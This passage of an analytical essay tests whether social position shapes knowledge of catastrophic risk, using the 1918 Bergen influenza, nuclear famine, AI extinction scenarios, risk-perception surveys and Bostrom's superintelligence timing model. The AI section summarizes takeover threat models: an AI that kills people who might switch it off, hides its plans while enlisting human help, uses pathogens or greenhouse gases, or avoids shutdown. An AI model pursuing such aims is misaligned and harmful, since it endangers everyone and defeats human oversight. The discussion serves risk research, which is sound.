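### Influenza in Bergen, 1918

Historians once made a similar assumption about the influenza pandemic of 1918–19, which killed between 50 and 100 million people. Between 1970 and 2000, they generally wrote that it had infected and killed all classes equally. Later research found that poorer people were more likely to die, but several scholars still thought that rich and poor had been equally likely to fall ill.

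Mamelund (2018), in *1918 pandemic morbidity*, tested this with an overlooked survey from Bergen, in Norway. Trained nurses had interviewed households in eight randomly chosen boroughs, covering 10,633 people, or almost 12% of the city. Mamelund used the size of each apartment as his measure of wealth and calculated how many people reported an influenza-like illness in each of three waves:

| Wave | One room | Two rooms | Three rooms | Four or more rooms |
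|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 1918 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 20.4% | 20.2% |
| October–December 1918 | 15.2% | 17.9% | 17.8% | 19.6% |
| January–March 1919 | 11.2% | 7.1% | 11.9% | 10.3% |

In the summer, people in small apartments were much more likely to fall ill. In the autumn, the order reversed, and people in the largest apartments had the highest rate. Over all three waves, 45.4% of people in one-room homes fell ill, compared with about 43% in the largest. These totals are nearly equal, but they don't show that the illness reached the poor first.

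In summer, the difference between the smallest and largest apartments was 6.7 percentage points and statistically significant at the 1% level. In autumn it was about 4.4 points and significant only at the 10% level, so it could plausibly be chance. A standard test on the published counts would give a stronger result, but it would treat each person as independent, even though people catch influenza from those they live with.

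The individual records are lost, so Mamelund could not take account of age or family size when he compared apartments. Some of the people in one-room homes may have been comfortable single people, not members of large, poor families. The illnesses were also self-reported, without laboratory tests. The sample included only 72 deaths, too few to show whether the poor died more often.

Mamelund suggests several reasons for the summer pattern. Poorer families lived in more crowded homes, and men who worked in transport, hotels and industry met more people. Richer families could leave the city for a summer holiday. He thinks people who fell ill in the summer gained immunity that protected them in the autumn, when the richer families were back.

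This is plausible, but immunity among those who had been ill cannot explain the whole reversal, because Mamelund had already removed most summer cases from the group he counted as at risk in the autumn. Any further protection must have come from unnoticed infections or from having fewer contagious people around. In nine US cities, poorer people were still more likely than richer people to fall ill that autumn. Either they had gained no such protection or some of those cities had no summer wave.

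Early illness matters to standpoint theory only if people learned something from it. The figures record who was ill but not what they knew. A hotel porter who caught influenza in July had some protection in October even if he had no idea why. He had probably also learned how fast influenza spread through a crowded apartment, and perhaps whether his employer would keep his job open.

But his experience could also have misled him. The summer wave was mild and the autumn wave was the deadliest, so a person who judged the disease by its effects in July would have underestimated it. People can learn from a precursor how a danger spreads and still misjudge how bad it will get. Mamelund recommends giving poorer people priority when vaccines are scarce in a future pandemic. That advice is based on their greater exposure, and it would be sound even if the early victims had learned nothing useful.

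### Famine after a nuclear war

Wealth did not keep the people of Bergen from eventually falling ill, and it might protect people in some northern countries even less after a nuclear war. Soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, spread around the world and block sunlight for years. Climate, crop and fishery models can give a rough idea of who would run out of food.

In one simulated war, India and Pakistan attack each other's cities and put 47 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. If international food trade stopped and farmers kept feeding their livestock as usual, the calories available in the second year would fall by 91% in Russia, 86% in the United States and 84% in China, but by only 22% in India and 20% in Pakistan. The soot would damage food supplies far more in rich and powerful countries that took no part in the war than in the two that fought it, mainly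 because crops at high latitudes are less able to withstand the cold. The calorie figures exclude the direct effects of the bombs, which would kill an estimated 164 million people.

A war between Russia and the United States and its allies could produce more than three times as much soot. Calories would then fall by about 99% in the United States and Russia and by 67% in India. More than five billion people could die. Australia could still feed its population, largely because its wheat would grow fairly well in the cooler climate, although refugees would probably arrive from countries that could not feed theirs.

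This catastrophe would reach every country but would not harm them all equally, and a country's poverty would not reliably predict how much it suffered. Within a country, the poorest people would probably suffer most. The calculations use national averages, as if everyone received the same share of food, but hundreds of millions of people were undernourished in 2020 even though the world produced more than enough. After a smaller war, countries in Africa and the Middle East that depend on imported grain could also suffer badly if exporters kept their harvests for themselves.

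How many people would starve would depend heavily on how governments and farmers responded. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* notes that the estimate of more than five billion deaths assumes no trade and little adaptation. Researchers who assume continued trade and large, rapid changes in food production find far fewer famine deaths. Even with 47 million tonnes of soot, there could be enough food for everyone if people ate the grain now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared the food equally across the world, but this would require extraordinary cooperation just after a nuclear war.

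Scientists inferred the danger of soot from physics and from smaller events such as volcanic eruptions and forest fires, rather than from experiencing hunger. Past hunger is more informative about how people respond. After the eruption of Tambora in 1815 ruined harvests in New England, farmers sold livestock they couldn't feed, and people ate fish they had previously disliked. People who have lived through a famine might also know who gets rations when there aren't enough. That knowledge would help planners prevent deaths, but not estimate how much the planet would cool.

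### A sudden takeover and a slower extinction

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites, concluded that current AI systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. The main scenarios for future systems differ in how long the harm would last and in who would be left:

| Scenario | Timing | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover by a superintelligence | Abrupt | None |
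| Extinction by pathogens or extreme heating | In stages | None in the end, but some communities would last longer |
| Accumulated disruption, then collapse | Years of smaller harms before a breakdown | Probably some, without a working civilization |
| Gradual disempowerment | Slow, perhaps with no obvious turning point | Possibly almost everyone, but with little influence |

The assumption of equal harm best fits the first scenario, which Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the "decisive" type in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. In it, a single superintelligent system starts the catastrophe, its influence spreads through every part of society, and no opposing force is strong enough to stop it.

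Her main example is Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain material it could use, not because it hates them. It can reach everyone and no one can withstand it, so exposure and vulnerability are both 1 for everyone, as with the physics experiment.

Whether an AI could kill everyone is a separate question. Researchers at RAND, a US research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to answer it in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that no scenario could conclusively show AI to be an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for ways an AI might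 cause extinction with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change.

They found that nuclear weapons probably would not be enough to kill everyone, even if the AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. Some people would survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But an AI could probably combine several pathogens so that almost everyone who caught them died. It would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. It could also make the whole planet uninhabitable by arranging the production of a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide.

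Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to win human help while hiding its plans, and the ability to keep operating without people once society began to collapse. He considers extinction very hard to bring about but not impossible.

Two of these requirements weaken the assumption of equal harm. If the AI had to keep working after society collapsed, people would die at different times, and the last survivors might be remote villagers or billionaires with stocked bunkers. If it needed human help, some people would be close enough to its preparations to see warning signs. A worker at a chemical plant, for example, might wonder why anyone had ordered so much of a powerful greenhouse gas, though she wouldn't necessarily realize what the order meant.

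Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replied that an AI would not have to kill everyone quickly, because once people had lost control they would probably never regain it. The AI might order one part of the population to kill another, or use a false pretext to get a few people to make weapons. The Observatory compares this to historical genocides, in which governments with fairly simple technology killed enormous numbers of people once they had power over them.

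This is a good answer to Vermeer's point about isolated communities, because hiding is less useful against an enemy with unlimited time. But it makes equal harm less likely. If the AI waited for centuries, many people would die naturally before the end, and those it used as killers would live longer than their victims. For a slow extinction, the universality argument applies to the loss of control, which would happen to everyone at roughly the same moment, and to the final outcome, but not to the years between them, when people's fates could be very different.

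### Collapse after years of smaller harms

Kasirzadeh's second type of catastrophe is "accumulative." Many smaller disruptions weaken economies, governments and public trust until an event that a healthier society could have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She illustrates it with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and AI systems single out some groups for unfair scrutiny. Small countries face economic isolation unless they side with the United States or China.

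In one scenario, hackers use AI to attack power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets. Years of deepfakes and propaganda have left people unwilling to trust one another or their governments, so riots spread and efforts to restore order fail. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The story's numbers are invented, not forecast, but they illustrate how unequal the harm could be before the collapse. Someone who lost her job in 2031 would have had years of trouble that a shareholder in an AI company might barely have noticed.

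Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived and recovered from earlier collapses of civilizations. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and daily life everywhere. This explains how a collapse could reach every country, but it does not show that the harm would be equal or that nobody could rebuild. A disease that spreads everywhere can still be much more dangerous to a bus driver than to someone who can work from home.

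Of the AI scenarios, this one best supports the critics of the universality argument. The early harms help cause the later collapse, so the people who suffer them have relevant evidence. Kasirzadeh recommends that oversight bodies in different sectors monitor smaller harms and share what they find, so that somebody notices when the harms start to reinforce one another. They would do well to ask workers and people under surveillance what has changed. But each person would know only part of the problem. An unemployed clerk might know nothing about weaknesses in the power grid, so somebody would have to combine the reports.

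### A gradual loss of influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a catastrophe that could be harder to notice than a collapse because it could look like prosperity for much of the way. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, pay for labor accounts for about 60% of national income, and consumer spending for about 70%. If AI replaces most workers, businesses will have less reason to care what ordinary people want, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens.

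This can happen without any AI plotting against anyone. A company that insists on careful human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and companies can use their growing wealth to push politics and culture toward further automation. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be "global and permanent."

Disempowerment by AI could be relative or, in the more severe case, absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may have plenty of money, but their share of economic power shrinks until almost all activity serves AI systems. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

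In the first case, most people might end up in a fairly similar position, living comfortably with almost no say in the future, but they would reach it at different times. Kulveit and colleagues mention capital ownership, government redistribution and basic income as ways people might keep an income after their work loses its value. Someone who owns shares would therefore be better protected than someone who lives on wages, especially in a country with a weak welfare system. In the second case, wealthy people might still be able to buy food and shelter for many years after poorer people had run out of both.

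Kulveit and colleagues warn that strong economic growth could hide the shift in power. People who were doing well might then be among the last to notice it, while someone whose employer had stopped consulting any human about her work would have an early hint. But a lost job is weak evidence of permanent disempowerment. Weavers and typists also lost work to machines, and other people went on running companies and governments. To tell whether this time was different, she would also need to know whether new jobs were appearing elsewhere and whether voters could still change policy.

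Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both underestimate how much people would resist. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and recent campaigns by screenwriters for rules on AI. He also thinks gradual scenarios assume too uniform a rollout. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, China's government keeps tighter control over technology, and the United States gives companies more freedom. AI would therefore spread at different speeds and with different effects, and some groups would depend on it for their living while others lost theirs.

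This is a fair criticism of the words "global and permanent," but resistance may not be enough. Jedlička notes that the Luddites had little lasting effect, and Kulveit and colleagues expect countries and companies that hold back to lose out to competitors. If a cautious country grew poorer than its rivals, its government might give in after a few years. The harm would then be uneven at first and more equal later, as in Bergen.

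The two kinds of scenario could also overlap. In a later statement for Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a researcher who had co-written the work on gradual disempowerment said that AI could cause extinction quickly, through a rogue system, or more slowly. A society might lose much of its influence over several years and then suffer a sudden takeover. People would have had time to learn from the first stage, but, as in the summer of 1918, those lessons might not prepare them for the second.

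If Jedlička is right about different speeds, the countries that adopt AI fastest could provide early evidence for the rest. A union official in a slower country could ask her counterparts abroad whether companies had kept their promises about human oversight, and whether anyone had managed to reverse a decision once an AI system was making it. Their answers would be useful even if everyone eventually faced the same loss, as long as they came while her own country could still choose differently.

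## Whether risk estimates follow social position, and what that shows

A union official and a company director could read the same reports from abroad and reach different estimates of the danger. Researchers have measured such differences for decades, mostly for familiar hazards such as pollution and smoking, and more recently for AI. Their surveys show fairly clearly that groups judge risks differently, but it is much harder to tell from them whose judgment is better.

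### White men and 25 hazards

The best-known result comes from a telephone survey of 1,512 English-speaking Americans in the winter of 1992–93 (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, 1994). Respondents rated the health risk to the American public from each of 25 hazards, including nuclear power, cigarettes, pesticides in food and radon, on a scale from 1 ("almost no health risk") to 4 ("high health risk").

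White men gave significantly lower risk ratings than white women for all 25 hazards, and differed significantly from nonwhite men on 20. Nonwhite men and women differed significantly only on stress. This counts against a biological explanation, because anything in women's biology that made them more cautious should affect nonwhite women too. Differences in income, education and political outlook did not account for the pattern. But the survey included only 214 nonwhite people and grouped Hispanic, Black, Asian and Native American respondents together, so it could have missed differences among them.

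Most white men rated risks about the same, on average, as everyone else. Flynn and colleagues removed the white men with the lowest ratings, one at a time, until the remaining white men had the same average as the other respondents. This took 246 of the 616 white men, or 40%, although *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, a follow-up that used a new national survey, gives the share as 30%. The 246 were richer, better educated and more conservative than the rest of the sample. They also trusted institutions more, with 48% saying that government and industry could manage technological risks properly, compared with 31% of the rest. Half of them opposed letting local residents close a badly run nuclear plant, twice the share among the rest. However, 124 women and nonwhite men gave ratings in the same low range.

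Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men see less risk because they "create, manage, control, and benefit from so much of it," while other people are more vulnerable and have less power. They acknowledged that their data could not fully test this.

A standpoint theorist might add that people who live with hazards know more about them. The survey offers some support for this. About 65% of nonwhite respondents agreed that there were serious environmental health problems where they lived, compared with about 45% of white respondents. Researchers could check those answers against neighborhood pollution records. But the 25 ratings were about the whole country, and living beside a waste site helps less in judging a national risk.

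### Worldviews and status

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2005) argued instead, in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, that people accept or dismiss claims of danger in whatever way protects the standing of their cultural group. On this account, a man whose status depends on industry will tend to doubt that industry harms people. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) later named this tendency in the title of their article *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*.

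The 2005 paper reports a survey of 1,844 Americans that placed each person on two scales. The first, from egalitarian to hierarchical, measured how far people accept social ranks and traditional roles. The second, from solidarist to individualist, measured whether people think society should look after its members or leave them to fend for themselves. Among the white men, 49% were both hierarchical and individualist, compared with 8% of the Black men.

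White men with a hierarchical, individualist worldview averaged 2.61 on a scale of concern about environmental risks. Egalitarian, solidarist white men averaged 3.23, not significantly different from the 3.38 average for Black men with the same worldview. Once Kahan and colleagues controlled for being a hierarchical white man, being female or Black no longer predicted greater concern.

They also asked whether abortion endangers women's health, a risk that should alarm hierarchical people more than egalitarians. As predicted, hierarchical respondents saw more danger, and hierarchical white women saw more than hierarchical white men did. This is hard to explain if high-status people simply fear less.

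The theory leaves much unexplained, though. Black respondents worried more about the health risks of abortion than white respondents even after the researchers controlled for worldview. Adding worldviews to the analysis of environmental concern increased the share of variation explained from 21% to only 27%.

Later research has supported parts of both accounts. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, hierarchical individualist white men, about a sixth of the US population, produce the whole "white male effect" on worry about climate change. But Kahan and colleagues mention one study in which Taiwanese-American men rated health and technology risks about as low as white men did, and another with a similar pattern among Asian men for certain risks. In a 2005 national survey in Sweden, men and women did not differ significantly in how much risk they perceived, but people with foreign backgrounds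 perceived more than others. Olofsson and Öhman (2015), in *Vulnerability, values and heterogeneity*, also found that gender mattered less in Sweden, and that men there rated some kinds of risk higher than women did. The cause of the American pattern seems to depend on how a society treats its groups.

These explanations have different implications for standpoint theory. If nonwhite Americans rate pollution as more dangerous because they live nearer to it, their ratings may contain information that other people lack. If people rate risks in ways that protect their status, the worried groups may be doing so too, since egalitarians have their own reasons to distrust industry. Both explanations may be true, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell them apart.

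### Worry about AI in general

The white male effect does not apply neatly to AI. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults whether AI's impact on society over the next 20 years would be positive or negative. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% expected a negative impact and 16% a positive one. The figures below also draw on *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (Pew Research Center, 2026) and *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

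| | Negative | Positive | Both equally | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 36% | 22% | 30% | 12% |
| Women | 43% | 11% | 31% | 15% |
| White | 43% | 15% | 30% | 12% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 18% | 29% | 18% |
| Black | 35% | 15% | 32% | 18% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 24% | 30% | 38% | 8% |

Women were again more worried than men, but this time white adults were the most negative racial group. Black and Hispanic adults were more often unsure, which accounts for some of the difference. These figures do not separate white men from white women, so white men could still be unusual. Among adults under 30, 48% expected a negative impact, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over.

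The University of Michigan's *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a smaller survey of 742 people. Transgender, nonbinary and disabled participants viewed AI more negatively than others did, but Black participants viewed it more positively than white participants. Being marginalized therefore doesn't reliably make people more worried about AI, and a claim about "marginalized groups" in general would hide important differences among them.

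The gap between men and women may have more to do with attitudes to uncertainty than with beliefs about AI. Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk* describes research on about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada, in which differences in attitudes and exposure to risk helped explain why women were more skeptical. Beatrice Magistro, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University (2026) that the gap in support for AI disappeared when women were certain about its effects on employment. Nobody can be certain about extinction, so a man and a woman could both put its probability at 5% and still disagree about whether that was acceptable.

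The 2025 Seismic report, a poll that Transformer cites, found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. Pew found a much smaller gap, 43% to 36%, which suggests that the results depend heavily on what pollsters ask. Every group in the Seismic poll ranked existential risk last among its worries, so women's greater concern about AI was mostly about other things.

The reported differences between countries are also mainly in general worry. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report that half of American adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and that concern was lower in many of 24 other countries. Someone might be more excited than concerned because AI could improve hospitals, and have no view on whether it could kill everyone.

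AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public. In 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 people who had written papers for AI conferences or presented at them. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 17% of the public. The closest question to catastrophe was whether AI would cause "major harm to humans." According to Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, 35% of the public and 20% of the experts thought it would. Major harm could fall far short of extinction, so this still measures general worry.

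The experts know more about AI than the public does, but they also expect to gain more from it. Of the experts, 76% thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Either their knowledge or the benefit they expect could explain their optimism. McClain and colleagues also found that 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive impact, a gap of 27 points, compared with 10 points between men and women in the public. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in business. Too few Black or Hispanic experts responded for Pew to report their views separately, so the survey cannot show whether race makes a difference among people with similar training.

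### Estimates of extinction

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey to ask for probabilities, contacted researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. Of these, 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. Each respondent to this part of the survey received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species."

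| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers. The wording covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, which is close to the strict definition of a universal catastrophe, but we can't tell from the answers how much of the probability belongs to each.

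The second question also got a higher answer than the first, even though losing control of advanced AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, but the wording seems to have affected the result. Ordinary people's answers can be far less stable. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on the form of the question. Estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events as examples. A researcher comparing two groups' estimates of extinction would therefore have to be sure that both had answered exactly the same question.

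*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the estimates depend on who answers. Before an event at Harvard University, attendees gave an average probability of 50.5% in reply to a slightly altered version of the first question, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already, so the difference is weak evidence about the public's views and almost no evidence about the danger itself.

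People who are more familiar with AI seem to be more concerned about extinction, at least when they also know the arguments about safety. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher risk estimates. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) asked students whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, quoted verbatim. About 40% agreed, and students who had taken a computer science class in AI were significantly more likely to agree.

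Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning what they had read about and what they believed. Respondents rated the claim that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The survey did not ask for probabilities, and only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

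Many respondents did not know the basic terms of the debate. For example, 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence," the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to stay in operation, or knew only the term. Respondents who knew the safety literature better were more concerned. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight," meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than people, 15% thought we could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the others.

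Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who are already worried have more reason to read that research, so worry could lead to familiarity instead. In a small test within his survey, he randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages, three warning about technological dangers and one ordinary news article, then asked about their beliefs again. Their views barely changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people completed it, but the result doesn't support the idea that information alone would bring the two sides together.

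Researchers' forecasts of AI progress also vary with where they come from. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. These forecasts concern when AI will become very capable, not how dangerous it will then be.

### Forecasters against experts

Experts were less worried than the public in Pew's survey, but they have been more worried than skilled forecasters about extinction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, brought experts on various global risks together with superforecasters. The median expert on AI put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups discussed the question for months and had a financial incentive to persuade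 each other, but their views moved very little.

The institute followed this up in 2023 by bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20%, and the skeptics' was about 0.1%. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The most useful one they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would report that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap.

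The answers to some of the tournament's shorter-term questions are now known. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. For example, the median superforecaster expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but it happened in 2025. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people with better records did not differ noticeably in their views on extinction from people with worse records.

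The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, launched in 2025, regularly asks several hundred experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, for forecasts about AI. In its early results, experts expected faster progress than the public did. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and when they differed they tended to expect less progress. Computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy gave broadly similar forecasts. Occupation may therefore affect forecasts of AI progress less than Field's survey suggests it affects views about danger.

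The disagreement between experts and superforecasters shows that two groups of intelligent people can face the same danger, read each other's arguments and still give risk estimates that differ by a factor of eight. It does not directly test standpoint theory, because neither group is disadvantaged.

### Telling insight from bias

A difference in risk estimates between groups supports the situated knowledge thesis, provided that the groups' social positions caused it. Such a cause is easier to believe in for race and sex than for occupation, because people often choose jobs that suit beliefs they already hold.

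But a difference between groups cannot establish epistemic privilege, because it does not show who is right. Among the 25 hazards from the 1990s, white men were much less likely than others to rate suntanning as a high risk, but only slightly less likely to rate computer screens that way. Suntanning does cause skin cancer, while most fears about radiation from screens have faded. A group that worries less about everything will judge exaggerated dangers well and real ones badly. The same is true of experts who are calm about AI, and the reverse is true of activists who are worried about it.

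For most hazards, researchers can eventually count the cases and compare them with what people expected. Nobody can do this for extinction. Suppose someone in 2022 had no idea whether to trust the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%, and gave each an even chance of being the right figure. If humanity is still here in 2100, Bayes' theorem gives the experts' figure a probability of:

0.97 / (0.97 + 0.9962) ≈ 49.3%

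Almost eight decades of survival would have shifted her probabilities by less than one percentage point. If humanity had died out instead, the probability that the experts' figure was right would have risen to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.0038), or about 89%, but no one would have been alive to calculate it. Survivors can therefore see only evidence for the lower estimate, and here that evidence is very weak.

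Survival is stronger evidence against very high estimates. If the risk were equally likely to be 90% or 0.38%, survival would reduce the probability of the higher figure from 50% to about 9%. Extreme pessimists can therefore lose credibility over time, but nobody could ever show that an optimist was wrong about extinction.

A fairer test would have the groups forecast precursors to the catastrophe. The questions would need clear answers within a few years, the groups would need to disagree about them beforehand, and the events would need to share a cause with the catastrophe. Forecasts of AI performance at the math olympiad meet the first two conditions, but they mainly show who understands the speed of progress. A person could be right about that and wrong about whether capable systems will be dangerous.

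Researchers could already do some of this with existing surveys. Grace and colleagues asked each participant when AI would be able to do four particular tasks, and many participants also answered a question about extinction. As those dates arrive, researchers could check whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of extinction risk, and whether participants educated in Asia were right to expect faster progress.

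A test for an advantage among disadvantaged people would need enough of them, which Pew's survey of experts lacked, and questions about matters where their position might help. Content moderators, engineers and executives could estimate how many reported problems a company will fix within six months, or how likely it is to delay a release after its staff object. If the moderators put the chance of a delay at 20%, the executives put it at 70%, and the company releases on schedule, the usual squared-error score is 0.04 for the moderators and 0.49 for the executives, where lower is better. One such result could easily be luck, but the same pattern across dozens of companies and decisions would be good evidence that the moderators understood how companies treat warnings.

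## Whether preferred remedies follow social position

Content moderators and executives could agree on every forecast about an AI company and still prefer different remedies, because preventing a catastrophe burdens some people much more than others, even when the catastrophe would kill everyone. A halt to AI development would cost shareholders money and might deprive a cancer patient of a cure. A race to be the first to build a safe system endangers everyone, but the winner's investors and government would collect most of the reward. When the United States restricts exports of advanced chips, researchers in countries that can't make their own may have to go without. Constant surveillance to catch anyone building something dangerous would annoy most people and could put a dissident in prison.

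A group's favorite remedy may therefore reveal what the remedy would cost its members, and nothing about how well they understand the danger.

### Five years left or fifty

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence if they care only about the length and quality of their own lives. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and aging, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure both.

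The basic trade-off needs only three numbers. Suppose a person has L years left without advanced AI. If someone builds it, she dies at once with probability p, and otherwise gains G extra years. Her expected remaining years are then (1 − p) × (L + G), which is more than L only if:

p < G / (L + G)

If going ahead would add 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk is 80% for someone with 5 years left and about 29% for someone with 50. Two people could read the same evidence, agree that the risk was 50%, and reasonably disagree about whether to go ahead because they have different stakes.

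Bostrom assumes a much larger gain. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left, and rejuvenation medicine would raise that to 1,400, so the limit is 97%. On the same assumption it is 99.6% for someone with 5 years left and 96.4% for someone with 50. Age then hardly affects whether a self-interested person should want superintelligence, but it still has a large effect on when. If safety research steadily reduces the risk, Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is:

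t = (1/r) × ln[ p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The annual death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. Suppose the risk today is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, which makes r about 0.105. For the person with 50 years left, m₀ is 1/50, and she does best to wait about 11 years, when the risk will be about 15%. For the person with 5 years left, m₀ is 1/5 and the bracketed expression is below 1, so he should want the launch today.

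Bostrom concludes that old, sick, poor or miserable people should generally prefer an earlier launch than comfortable people should, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should also move faster. This challenges the expectation that disadvantaged people will favor caution.

But his conclusion depends on who would get the treatment. If a person would receive it only with probability a, the limit falls to aG / (L + aG). Someone with 5 years left and a one in ten chance of getting the 20-year treatment should accept a risk of at most 29%, the same as a healthy person with 50 years left who is certain to get it. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he leaves such questions aside. A woman whose clinic spent years waiting for a drug that was already on sale in richer countries has useful evidence about a, though she may know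 no more than anyone else about p.

Position can also help people judge what a longer life is worth. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who would have made decisions for them underestimated how reluctant they were to lose time. Bostrom says that people in the patients' situation seem best placed to judge. This is close to a claim of epistemic privilege, though it concerns the value of survival rather than the chance of catastrophe.

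### What a calculation about one's own life omits

The formula leaves out future generations and duties to other people. Bostrom omits future generations deliberately and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote it in favor of speed anyway, although it assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that a view concerned only with existing people might be one part of a more plausible theory, so its implications were worth working out.

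Häggström is a counterexample to any simple link between age and preference. In *Full speed ahead* he gives his age as 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. By Bostrom's reasoning he should be more impatient than a student, but he finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent." Bostrom anticipates such cases, noting that people may disagree about how dangerous the technology is or how good life would be afterwards, and that a grandmother may accept a delay that is bad for her because she wants her grandchild to live.

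Averages can also hide who bears the losses. Bostrom notes that p could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97% of people would pass his simplest test if the remaining 3% each lived another 1,400 years, because average remaining life would be 42 years instead of 40. His later models give less weight to extra years as life gets longer, which makes such a launch less attractive. Still, the example shows why a person who understands the odds might reject the calculation, since she might doubt that she would be in the 3%.

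Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, objects to treating p as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects the picture of building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice," because the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems. Bostrom partly allows for this, since research lowers the risk each year in his timing model. But a small number of people make these choices, and their interests may differ from everyone else's. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would make sense for humanity. Bostrom raises the opposite possibility, that the people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very sick, and so will keep postponing a launch that dying people need.

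### Delay and surveillance

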